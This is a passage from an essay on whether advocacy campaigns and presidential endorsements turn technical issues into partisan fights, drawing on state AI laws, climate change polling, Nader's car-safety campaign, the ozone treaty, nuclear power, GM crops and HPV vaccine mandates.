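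Suppose advocates win unanimous support for a notice requirement, then ask for licensing and lose every Republican. Those Republicans may never have supported licensing, so the split alone wouldn't show that the campaign drove them away. Showing that would require evidence that some of them would have voted for licensing if different people had proposed it. The Illinois votes fit the idea of a pseudo-consensus but don't prove it, because most legislators never explained their reasons and many Republicans also accepted the next step.

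Jacobson and colleagues also expected early cooperation to become harder for reasons that don't depend on campaigners becoming more partisan. AI developers had lobbied little in these states and had often relied on their customers to defend the technology, but they would organise better with experience. The industries that AI threatened, such as bail, might adapt or disappear, leaving Republicans with less pressure from business to regulate. As the effects of AI became clearer, legislators would have less reason to defer to academics about unknown risks.

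The study covers five laws in three states, too few to establish which trigger matters most, especially as the triggers often appeared together. It also includes only bills that passed, which excludes any that party conflict killed. This probably makes the parties look more cooperative than they were.

The evidence ends in 2022, before the federal disputes over AI that began in 2023. The laws also governed particular uses of AI, such as setting insurance prices, and none dealt with the most advanced general-purpose models or the risk of catastrophe. Legislators might treat a limit on the companies that build those models like the insurance bill, because it would impose duties on a powerful industry, or like the Idaho courts bill, because it would address a danger on which the parties had no established positions.

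### When a president takes a side

These state bills became law without a president making them a national cause. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), the political scientist Frances Lee argued that a president's support can itself divide the parties in Congress, even on an issue that was not partisan before.

*The Unpersuaded*, a New Yorker article by Klein (2012), recounts one of Lee's examples, a mission to Mars. In January 2004 President George W. Bush proposed sending people there. According to Lee, Democrats had no position on the subject until then, but they soon began to call the plan a waste of money. The White House had hinted that the mission would feature in the State of the Union address, but then left it out.

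To test whether this was typical, Lee collected about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. She separated votes on issues that normally divide liberals from conservatives, such as raising taxes, from nearly 4,000 votes on issues with little ideological content. She then compared votes on which the president had taken a position with votes on which he had not.

Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reports that 39 per cent of votes on less ideological issues split along party lines when the president took no position, and 56 per cent when the president took one. Klein puts the lower figure at about a third. Even with a presidential position, 44 per cent of these votes did not divide the parties. Issues that already divided them also became more divisive when a president took a position.

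Lee found that the parties were further apart on the president's agenda even after controlling for what each vote was about and for other influences on party voting. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to presidents speaking up more often about contentious subjects. The evidence is still weaker than an experiment would provide, because presidents do not choose their causes at random.

Lee's explanation is that members of Congress care about who gets the credit. A president's success helps the president's party at the next election and hurts the other, so the opposing party has a reason to resist even a proposal it might otherwise like. Members may also have more sincere reasons. For example, a Democrat could have favoured military action in Iraq but doubted that Bush would manage it well. The electoral motive is probably weaker in countries with several parties, where opponents may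 later govern together.

In *Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support* (2016), Travis Baker analysed more than 6,000 votes in Congress between 1971 and 2010. Baker took each president's priorities from the most recent State of the Union address and compared members of the two parties who otherwise had the same voting records. Baker reports that opposition members were about 6 per cent less likely to support these priorities, and that the gap grew the more the president emphasised an issue. The effect is modest but could decide a close vote.

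Neither result shows that only the opposing party shifted. Lee found that presidents were good at persuading members of their own party, and a party-line vote can also occur because the president's party unites. This matters for passing a law, especially where a simple majority is enough, because a bill may gain more votes from a newly united party than it loses from the opposition.

A party sometimes turns against its own idea when a president from the other party adopts it. In 1993, Republicans promoted a requirement for individuals to have health insurance as an alternative to President Bill Clinton's health plan, and dozens of Republican senators co-sponsored plans containing one over the following decade. When President Barack Obama adopted the requirement, congressional Republicans opposed it. If AI followed this pattern, Republicans could stop supporting a safety measure they had designed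 once a Democratic president championed it. Trump's public stand against heavy regulation could similarly have pushed Democrats towards stricter rules.

Obama's advisers tried to avoid the problem in 2010 by keeping quiet about a cut in payroll tax, which some Republicans seemed willing to accept. David Axelrod, one of the advisers, told Klein they had feared that mentioning it in speeches might "pollute the issue". The cut became part of a tax deal after that year's elections. But Obama and the Republican Speaker of the House, John Boehner, spent much of the following summer negotiating in private and failed to reach a deal.

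## Did climate advocates turn Republicans against climate policy?

In September and early October 1997, 73 per cent of strong Democrats and 68 per cent of strong Republicans in the United States thought the world had probably been getting warmer. In autumn 2025, 94 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans told Muhlenberg College (2025) that there was solid evidence of rising temperatures. The wording differs and the later poll covers all supporters of each party, but the gap had grown from five points to about 42. In between, Democratic politicians and environmental campaigners had made climate change one of their main causes. If they drove Republicans away, the case is a warning against tying a technical danger to one party.

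### When the parties moved apart

In *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) compared opinion before and after a publicity campaign by President Bill Clinton's government. They interviewed 688 people before the campaign and 725 others afterwards. The campaign opened with a White House conference on 6 October 1997 and sought support for the Kyoto treaty, which would limit rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Clinton and Vice President Al Gore argued that warming was a real threat, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubt. Television stories on the subject rose from 12 in the three months before the campaign to 224 in the next three.

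Opinion in the country as a whole barely changed, but strong supporters of the two parties moved apart:

| View | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73%, 87% | 68%, 69% | 5, 18 |
| The world will warm in future | 75%, 77% | 66%, 55% | 9, 22 |
| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88%, 94% | 84%, 80% | 4, 14 |
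| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut air pollution | 74%, 84% | 67%, 70% | 7, 14 |

Republicans moved away from Clinton on only two of these four questions, and sharply on only one. Across all four, Democrats moving towards Clinton account for about three-quarters of the widening gap between the parties. Strong partisans made up only part of each sample, so chance could explain the smaller shifts.

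The same researchers also described the surveys in *American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article for the magazine *Resources*. Among strong partisans who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, the gap between the parties over whether it had been happening grew from 1 point to 20. Among those who said they knew more, it grew from 9 to 11. This result fits poorly with Zaller's model, which predicts the widest split among people who follow politics closely, although people's ratings of their own knowledge are a rough guide to how closely they follow politics. It fits better with the simpler idea that people rely on party leaders when a subject is new to them.

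The larger split came about a decade later. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* (2024) tracks the average gap between the parties on whether warming has been happening and whether people have at least partly caused it. The gap was 8 points in 1997 and 1998, reached 30 in 2011, stayed between 24 and 28 from 2012 to 2020, and was 35 in 2024.

Republicans at first became more concerned about global warming, though more slowly than Democrats. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who expected it to seriously threaten them in their lifetimes rose from 21 per cent in 1997 to 29 per cent in 2008, while the Democratic share rose from 36 to 50 per cent. In 2008, Barack Obama and his Republican opponent for president, John McCain, had nearly identical positions on climate policy, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016). Anthony Leiserowitz,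 who directs Yale University's programme on climate communication, told Axios (2018) that Republican belief in climate change peaked during McCain's campaign and had dropped 14 per cent by 2010.

Republicans' views have shifted much more on what causes warming than on whether it is happening. In 2020, 67 per cent of them still told Resources for the Future's pollsters that the world had been warming. For 2024 the institute gives both 54 and 43 per cent, so the size of the latest fall is unclear. In 2001, 72 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans blamed human pollution for rising temperatures. By March 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 per cent, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), which let people answer that they were unsure, found a similar gap, with 75 per cent of Democrats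 and 21 per cent of Republicans blaming human activity.

According to Pew figures in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. But majorities of both parties favoured seven of the 22 policies that Resources for the Future asked about in 2024. Among Republicans, 61 per cent wanted to cut emissions from power plants, but only 16 per cent wanted the government to encourage the manufacture of electric cars.

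### Messages from Democratic politicians

The strongest evidence that Democrats repelled Republican voters comes from *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020). The paper argues that Republicans grew sceptical largely in response to out-group cues, meaning signals from Democratic leaders.

They combined answers to 172 poll questions into a single measure of climate scepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. They then used software to analyse news coverage of climate change, measuring messages from each party along with other possible influences on opinion. This let them test whether the messages or the scepticism changed first. If Democratic messages increase in spring and Republican scepticism rises in summer by more than its own past would predict, the messages may have contributed, but they cannot have started a rise that came before them. Republican scepticism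 was strongly associated with Democratic messages, and the messages tended to come earlier.

This ordering is useful evidence, but it comes from only 56 quarters over 14 years, and a lot else happened in that time. A climate bill that prompts Democrats to make speeches can also prompt fuel companies to buy advertisements and talk radio hosts to complain. Republican scepticism could then follow Democratic speeches without being caused by them.

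Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment on about 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers. Because participants were randomly assigned what to read, no outside event can explain the difference. However, people on such websites are not representative of the country, and the experiment could not show how long the effect lasted.

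Merkley and Stecula made a broader case in *Unbalanced*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems. At various points, they report, Democratic leaders appeared in more than half of news stories about climate change, and 90 to 100 per cent of their messages supported climate science or action. Republican leaders appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in under 10 per cent of stories, and their messages were ambiguous. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20 per cent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. A Republican voter who followed the news would have had a much clearer idea of the Democrats' position than of his own party's.

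That explains the years before 2008 better than the years after. Republican politicians became more hostile under Obama, as the anti-tax Tea Party movement grew, and by his second term over 40 per cent of their messages opposed either the science or policies to limit warming. Republican voters' belief in climate change fell most clearly in Obama's first two years. They could have been reacting against a Democratic president, following their own leaders, or both.

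### The organised campaign of doubt

A rival account blames companies and conservative groups that set out to make the science look uncertain. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes a small number of scientists who worked with conservative think tanks to challenge the evidence on warming. Some of these scientists had earlier disputed the dangers of tobacco smoke. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap traced how the think tanks published attacks on climate science in the 1990s and supplied sceptical witnesses to Congress after Republicans won control of it in 1994.

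In a 2016 study, the sociologist Justin Farrell analysed 40,785 texts that 164 organisations opposed to climate action had produced between 1993 and 2013. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to produce texts meant to polarise the issue, and the funding was also associated with the themes they chose. Farrell's data cover what these groups wrote and who funded them, but not how many voters read the texts or changed their minds.

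Merkley and Stecula think few Republican voters got their doubts from climate deniers in the news. In the coverage they examined from 1984 to 2014, people or groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of articles. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 per cent of their messages denied the science, mostly around the Kyoto negotiations. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from about 45 per cent of coverage in 1997 to about 10 per cent in 2014, while Republican voters were becoming more doubtful. Krosnick and his colleagues likewise found that only 15 per cent of newspaper stories and 8 per cent of television stories expressed outright doubt in the last three months of 1997.

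Counting news stories misses other ways doubt could spread. Business groups paid for advertisements during the 1997 debate, and people also argued about warming on talk radio and websites. More importantly, an organised campaign can influence politicians without reaching voters directly. If a think tank persuades forty Republican senators to oppose climate action, Republican voters can hear that opposition from their party without ever hearing of the think tank. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have had an important influence on Republican officeholders.

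Speeches in Congress show when those officeholders changed. Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020), in *‘Time to Wake Up’*, analysed 2,727 speeches from 1996 to 2015 that mentioned climate change at least twice. They used software to group words that often occur together into 18 topics, such as extreme weather, energy production and denial of the science. In 1996 the parties gave statistically indistinguishable amounts of attention to the topics that later separated them. In the following years Democrats talked more about storms, health and green jobs, and Republicans talked more about the costs of legislation and what they saw as flaws in the science.

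In these speeches, Republicans said more than Democrats about climate policy itself, although newspaper readers may have seen mostly Democrats discussing climate change. In June 2008 the Senate debated a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Republicans spoke at length against it, while Democrats said little in its defence, partly because petrol was approaching $4 a gallon and they did not want to raise energy bills. Conservatives had once liked permit trading because it uses a market, but Republicans came to attack it as "cap-and-tax".

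The two accounts mostly explain different steps in the Republican shift. Organised doubt better explains why so many Republican politicians came to oppose action on climate change, which their presidential candidate took seriously in 2008, while party cues better explain how millions of voters who never read a think tank report came to hold similar opinions. The evidence doesn't show how much of the partisan gap would remain if either cause were removed.

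### Evolution and other countries

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether political leaders influence conservatives' doubts about climate science, or whether conservatives would have rejected it anyway because they distrust scientists or dislike regulation. The study compared climate change with evolution, where many American conservatives also reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who took in more political news were much more likely to doubt global warming, but no more likely to doubt evolution. Political messages would produce that difference, since American politicians argue about climate change constantly and rarely about evolution, whereas a general distrust of science would not.

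Tesler also found that in the 1990s, before the media presented warming as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. This fits poorly with Kahan's theory that people's values lead them to dismiss industrial dangers as soon as they learn about them. A survey experiment suggested that Americans would doubt man-made warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution.

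The United States was the only nation in the comparison where interest in politics significantly predicted both greater doubt among conservatives and greater belief among liberals. Left-wing and Green parties have campaigned on climate change in many other countries, often more radically than American Democrats, so support from the left alone cannot explain the American pattern. One likely difference is that prominent conservatives elsewhere accepted the science. In the late 1980s, Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, gave speeches about the danger of warming. Many other countries also have more than two main parties, which may weaken the reaction against any one of them.

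Tesler's evidence is about political rhetoric in general, which conservative voters heard from Republican politicians and commentators as well as from Democrats. It therefore supports the view that leaders caused the split, but it doesn't show which party's leaders were mainly responsible.

### Al Gore, politician and campaigner

None of this research tests the effect of what campaigners did. Merkley and Stecula measured messages from politicians and used endorsements from politicians in their experiment. Researchers would have to compare, for example, a group that endorses Democrats with one that endorses nobody, or the same appeal from an environmental organisation and from a scientist, to learn whether a campaign group's conduct matters. Even if Republicans react against Democratic leaders, they might not have reacted against activists whom no Democratic leader had joined.

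Al Gore's career shows why climate advocacy is hard to separate from Democratic politics. He was vice president during the Kyoto negotiations and the Democratic candidate for president in 2000. After losing, he became the world's best-known climate campaigner, and in 2006 his slide show became the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. Around the time of its release, 75 per cent of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him. Any count of Democratic messages in the news that includes Gore's will therefore include some climate advocacy.

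In The Conversation's *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, Stecula and Merkley report that Gore appeared in 48 per cent of Fox News stories on climate change in 2006 and 57 per cent in 2007. Jim Inhofe, a Republican senator and the best-known denier of climate science in Congress, appeared in none of the stories in 2006 and 1 per cent in 2007. Elsewhere, Gore appeared in only 17 per cent of stories in the largest newspapers and 23 per cent of network television broadcasts in 2007. Fox's editors chose how often to show their largely conservative audience a Democrat it disliked. Advocates who decline to work with politicians may still have little control over whom the other side's media associate with their cause.

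Researchers disagree about whether the film divided people. The Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) argues that it did, citing Gallup polls in which the gap between Democrats and Republicans who worried at least a fair amount about warming grew from 24 points in 2006 to 35 in 2008. It also quotes Leiserowitz, whose team studied the film's audience and concluded that the film engaged some people but put off at least as many others because they already disliked Gore. McCright and the sociologist Robert Brulle replied that no reputable researcher would blame Gore for the split.

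That reply is too strong, given Leiserowitz's view, but the polls are also weak evidence against Gore. The gap had been growing since 1997, and comparing two years cannot separate the film's effect from that of everything else in the news. Leiserowitz also observed that Republican belief peaked in 2008, which is hard to reconcile with a large backlash in 2006. The film may have widened the gap mainly by making Democrats more worried, much as Clinton's campaign did. Corner (2017) sensibly concludes in *Al Gore's Inconvenient Sequel could just make climate rift worse* that Gore did not cause the divide but became a focus for it.

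If Gore did repel Republicans, the reason could have been who he was or what he said. He was a famous Democrat, and Nicholson's experiments suggest that famous partisans repel the other party more than other endorsers do. He also described catastrophe in biblical terms and told Americans they would have to change how they lived, as many campaigners with no party ties have done. Showing Republicans the same slide show presented by an unknown scientist would help to show whether they were reacting to Gore or to his message.

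### Could campaigners have kept politicians out?

Climate change probably could not have stayed out of party politics for long. Cutting emissions means changing how a country produces electricity, runs its cars and heats its homes, and only governments can require that. Once scientists had announced a consensus in 1995 and countries had begun to negotiate the Kyoto treaty, an American president had to take a position. Merkley and Stecula advise keeping scientific issues out of party politics where possible, but they say that issues like climate change, which need a large policy response, were bound to attract politicians. They contrast it with genetically modified food, which was already on sale across the country and did not need Congress to act.

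Pielke argues in *The Legacy of Al Gore's "An Inconvenient Truth" 20 Years Later* that Gore drew climate researchers into partisan advocacy by urging them to get involved in politics. The researchers could have refused, but Gore's film came out nine years after strong Democrats and strong Republicans first split, so refusing would not have prevented the split.

Campaigners could also have tried harder to make Republicans the public face of the cause. Merkley and Stecula recommend this, citing other researchers' evidence that Republican voters deny the science less when they hear Republican leaders accept it. Ronald Reagan backed the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shows that a Republican president could lead on a global environmental danger. Republican allies were available on climate change too. McCain was one, John Warner co-sponsored the 2008 Senate bill, and two Maryland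 congressmen, Wayne Gilchrest and Roscoe Bartlett, gave speeches on the science of melting ice and rising seas.

Those allies did not keep their party behind climate policy, and campaigners could not control whether they stayed in power. McCain lost the presidential election and with it his position as the party's leader. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his seat in a 2010 primary, though he had also angered conservatives over other issues, including the bank bailout.

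The remedies that campaigners promote are more clearly their own choice. The Breakthrough Institute describes an experiment in which Kahan's team had people read an article before judging climate science. People divided more over the science after reading about limits on carbon emissions than after reading an unrelated article, and less after reading about nuclear power or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to cool it). A campaign that included nuclear power might have met less resistance. It would also have lost some supporters, since in 2024 only 38 per cent of Democrats favoured tax breaks for building nuclear plants, compared with 55 per cent of Republicans.

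Fewer Democratic speeches would not have guaranteed Republican agreement either. George Marshall, a writer on climate communication, replied to Merkley and Stecula in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide* that people's attitudes also come from their experience, worldview and the groups they belong to.

Keeping quiet would also have left fewer people who cared strongly about the issue. Most Americans already agreed with Clinton that warming was real before the 1997 campaign, but the campaign raised the share who called the issue extremely important to them personally from 9 to 11 per cent, an increase of more than five million people. Krosnick and his colleagues point out that such people are the most likely to write to their representatives and give money to campaigns. They have since become concentrated in one party. In 2024, 37 per cent of Democrats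 called global warming extremely important to them, compared with 5 per cent of Republicans, so Republican politicians have few voters of their own who would punish them for doing nothing.

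## Does confrontational advocacy always divide the parties?

Al Gore was both a politician and a campaigner, so the climate case can't show which role put Republicans off. Campaigns in which famous politicians played a smaller part are a better test of whether confrontation itself ties a cause to one party. Confrontational advocates publicly blame a company, an industry or a government for a danger and try to force it to change, for example through exposés, lawsuits, boycotts or protests. Campaigners used this approach against carmakers, the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Only nuclear power ended with a clear gap between Republican and Democratic voters, and that gap is much smaller than the one over climate change. The campaign to make a vaccine against HPV compulsory for schoolgirls relied on lobbying rather than confrontation, but it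 still started a political fight.

### Ralph Nader and the carmakers

In 1965 about 49,000 Americans died in road accidents. The federal government regulated the safety of trains, aircraft and ships but left cars to the states, and more than half the states had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Carmakers blamed drivers and bad roads.

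Ralph Nader, a lawyer, blamed the carmakers. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused them of selling cars that were hard to control and that injured their occupants in crashes. He singled out the Corvair, a sporty model from General Motors (GM). Weingroff (2021) recounts in *A Moment in Time*, a history for the Federal Highway Administration, that Nader also attacked the country's road safety organisations, which he said the car and insurance industries funded as a cheap alternative to building safer vehicles. His targets included a committee set up by President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, but he also criticised the federal government's record while a Democrat, Lyndon Johnson, was president.

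GM's lawyer hired private detectives to find something that would discredit Nader. They asked his friends and relatives why he wasn't married and whether his parents' Lebanese origins had made him anti-Semitic. The press found out, and in March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised Senate hearing. Nader's book became a bestseller.

Democrats led the work in Congress, where Senator Abraham Ribicoff chaired the hearings and took Nader on as an unpaid adviser. Three Republicans sat on the subcommittee, and the Levin Center describes strong support from both parties throughout. Johnson's bill would have allowed the government to set safety standards but not required it to. Ribicoff wanted the standards to be compulsory, and the Senate Commerce Committee agreed despite the industry's opposition, according to the University of Delaware. The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes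 to 0 in June 1966, and the House approved the final version by 365 to 0 in August.

The resulting law banned the sale of new cars that did not meet federal standards, gave inspectors access to factories, required companies to tell owners about safety defects and allowed fines. The trade paper *Automotive News* complained that the law had taken away the industry's freedom, but a Ford vice president who had represented the carmakers at the hearings called it constructive.

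Some of this success was luck. When Ribicoff's chief aide heard that two men had followed Nader into a Senate office building, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." Campaigners can't count on their opponents to make this mistake. Democrats also held about two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, so Republicans had little chance of blocking the bill and little to gain by trying. Republicans may have voted for the bill without enthusiasm, but their votes show that a public attack on one of America's largest industries, taken up by leading Democrats, did not make opposition to car safety a Republican cause.

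### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were damaging the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. American environmental groups focused on spray cans, which used CFCs to push out deodorant or hairspray. Spray cans were a good target because shoppers could easily switch to pumps and roll-ons, and many did. In 1975 Oregon banned CFC sprays, and the manufacturer Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its products. Federal agencies began preparing a national ban under President Gerald Ford, a Republican, and it took effect in 1978 under Jimmy Carter, a Democrat.

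CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and cleaning solvents, and their makers resisted further limits. In 1986 a spokesman for DuPont, the largest producer, said no immediate crisis demanded "unilateral regulation", according to *This Day in History*, an environmental history website. By then British scientists had reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and Senator John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, had chaired hearings on the danger. In September 1986 the industry's main lobby group said it would accept an international limit on the growth of CFC production.

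The sharpest political fight took place inside Ronald Reagan's administration. Reagan disliked regulation, and some of his more conservative advisers opposed a treaty. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, shows that an analysis by Reagan's economists helped decide the argument. They found that doing nothing would cost the country far more than a ban would cost industry. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) suggests that the United States also wanted to impose on other countries the level of protection it already enforced at home. American companies had given up CFC sprays years before many of their foreign competitors, so a treaty would spread the burden.

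The Montreal Protocol of 1987 froze CFC production and then cut it in stages to half its earlier level by 1999. The Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988 after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*.

Senators of both parties voted for the ozone treaty before DuPont, its largest target, had agreed to stop making CFCs. DuPont's chairman was still refusing at the start of March 1988, and the company changed its position about three weeks later, after the vote, according to a timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. This order of events only partly supports the common view that the agreement came about because substitutes gave industry a reason to stop fighting. The prospect of substitutes probably made companies more willing to accept limits in 1986, and it certainly made the later complete phase-out easier.

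### Nuclear power

The campaign against nuclear power was larger and more disruptive. In spring 1977 about 2,000 members of the Clamshell Alliance, a New England protest group, occupied the construction site of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, and police arrested 1,414 of them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. At least 65,000 people marched in Washington that May, and nearly 200,000 attended a rally in New York in September.

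American nuclear rules became much stricter. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Legislators passed the law partly to head off a tougher ballot measure, which voters rejected that June by about two to one. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped granting operating licences for several months. It then ordered changes to control rooms and staff training, and in 1980 began requiring plans to protect or evacuate people within about ten miles of a plant.

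It is hard to say how much of this the protesters achieved. A federal court had forced regulators to examine reactors' environmental effects as early as 1971, and a serious fire at an Alabama plant in 1975 led to new fire protection rules. Three Mile Island would have produced tighter rules even without the protests. Utilities were also cancelling reactors because building costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. One of Seabrook's two planned reactors opened in 1990. The protests didn't prevent strict regulation, but they may not have been its main cause.

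The parties did move apart on nuclear power. In 1980 the Democratic platform promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly manner as other fuels became available, while the Republican platform called for more nuclear power. President Carter, the Democratic candidate, had not wanted to abandon nuclear power, so activists pulled the party further than he wanted to go. Voters in the two parties still differed in 2024 when asked about tax breaks for nuclear plants.

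Yet that same year Congress voted 88 to 2 in the Senate and 393 to 13 in the House to pass the ADVANCE Act, which directed regulators to speed up reactor licensing. By then many Democrats wanted nuclear power because it generates electricity without warming the climate. Among these cases, nuclear power is the best example of confrontation preceding a party divide, but the divide was partial and later narrowed in Congress.

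### Genetically modified crops

American genetically modified (GM) soya reached Europe in 1996, months after the British government had admitted that a cattle disease had probably killed people who ate infected beef. Many Europeans no longer trusted official assurances about food. Greenpeace and other groups tried to block shipments, pressured supermarkets and destroyed crops. In 1999 Peter Melchett, Greenpeace's British director and a former Labour minister, led a group that cut down GM maize in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted them of criminal damage.

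British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand foods. Several governments blocked approvals, and the European Union authorised no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Laws passed in 2003 required companies to trace GM ingredients and to label any food in which GM material made up more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. In 2015 the EU let member states ban GM crops from their fields, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. The main rules stood for two decades, until negotiators agreed in December 2025 to relax them for many gene-edited plants.

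Opposition to GM crops in Europe came from both left and right. France joined the blockade of new approvals in 1999 under a Socialist prime minister, and in 2008, under a conservative president, it banned the only GM maize grown there. A conservative minister introduced Germany's ban on the same maize in 2009. Green parties campaigned hardest. They were small, but other parties sometimes needed them as coalition partners.

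American campaigners fought mainly for labels. Californians rejected compulsory labelling in 2012 by 51 per cent to 49, after food and seed companies had spent about $45 million opposing it. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014. Two years later Congress overrode it with a softer national rule that let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The rule passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117, with support from both parties.

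Republican and Democratic voters hardly differed on GM foods. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats thought these foods were worse for people's health than other foods. This may be partly because, as Merkley and Stecula argued, Congress did not need to act, so party leaders had little reason to take sides. The American campaign avoided a party split but won only a weak rule, while the fiercer European campaign won some of the strictest rules in the world.

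### Two vaccines against cancer

In June 2006 American regulators approved Gardasil, the drug company Merck's vaccine against HPV, the sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer. Merck had asked for a fast review reserved for serious diseases, which limited the first approval to girls and women. It then lobbied state legislatures to require the vaccine for school attendance. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, argue that these two choices turned an ordinary health measure into a cultural fight. News coverage came to focus on vaccinating 11-year-old girls against a sexually transmitted disease. Merck also paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group of women state legislators that Kahan and Landrum say was well known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.

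Merck did have a powerful Republican on its side. It gave money to the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas and a favourite of religious conservatives. In February 2007 Perry ordered the vaccination of girls entering the sixth grade, but let parents refuse. Critics said that the order encouraged promiscuity, overrode parents and exposed children to a new vaccine with unknown long-term effects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uproar over HPV vaccine order*. Legislators also resented that Perry had bypassed them. JURIST's *Texas House votes to rescind cervical cancer vaccine order* (2007) reported that the Texas House voted by 118 to 23 to cancel the order. Neither party had 118 members in the House, so members of both must have voted against the order.

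Merck had already suspended its campaign on 20 February. The Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health, noted that critics of the mandates included mainstream public health organisations as well as supporters of sexual abstinence. *HPV Vaccination Mandates* (Colgrove, Abiola and Mello, 2010) counts 24 states that considered mandates in 2006 and 2007, of which only two adopted one. It attributes this to the vaccine's newness, the way HPV spreads, Merck's involvement and activists who opposed vaccines. None of these is a party dispute, though politicians could disagree about each of them.

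Polls show some difference between the parties, but mandates were widely unpopular. Penn Today's *Annenberg Survey Finds Little Support for Mandatory HPV Vaccinations* reported that only 15.8 per cent of Americans supported requiring the vaccine in schools in the first half of 2007. The issue returned in 2011, when Michele Bachmann attacked Perry's order while both were seeking the Republican nomination for president. YouGov's *GOP's Latest Disagreement* (2011) found that Republican voters opposed the order by 44 per cent to 33, while the country overall was more evenly divided. A poll for the left-wing website Daily Kos that year put support for a mandate at 22 per cent among all respondents and 17 per cent among Republicans. The dispute was more about sex and parents' rights than about party, and there were Republicans on both sides.

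Hepatitis B, like HPV, can spread through sex and cause cancer. In the 1990s the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B, and states steadily added the vaccine to their school requirements. They usually did so through health officials, to whom legislatures had delegated the decision. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, reports that about 90 per cent of children had the hepatitis B vaccine while states were arguing about the HPV vaccine. By 2013 only 33 per cent of adolescent girls and 7 per cent of boys had completed the HPV course. He thinks the main difference is that parents first heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from their children's doctors and about the HPV vaccine from political news. Religious groups had opposed making the HPV vaccine compulsory, but not its approval.

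The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines also differ in ways unrelated to advocacy. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so doctors can recommend the vaccine for infants without mentioning sex. The HPV vaccine required three doses at an age when healthy children seldom see a doctor. Low HPV vaccination rates may result from the lack of mandates rather than from controversy. Rhode Island is a better test of a quiet approach, because it required the HPV vaccine in 2015 through its usual administrative process. Few places have followed. *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States* (Mohamed and Karimi, 2026) lists mandates only in Virginia, Rhode Island, Hawaii and Washington, D.C.

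The hepatitis B vaccine also became contested eventually, despite its quiet start. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked changes to national vaccine recommendations, including those for hepatitis B, in a lawsuit over whether the government had bypassed required procedures.

Two experiments tested how news of controversy affects support for mandates. For *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (2010), Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues had 598 Americans read a short invented news report about a proposed HPV vaccine mandate. Politicians and medical experts supported the mandate in one version and disagreed about it in the other, which did not give their reasons. Support was 37.3 per cent among those who read about agreement and 22.8 per cent among those who read about disagreement. General attitudes to vaccines did not change.

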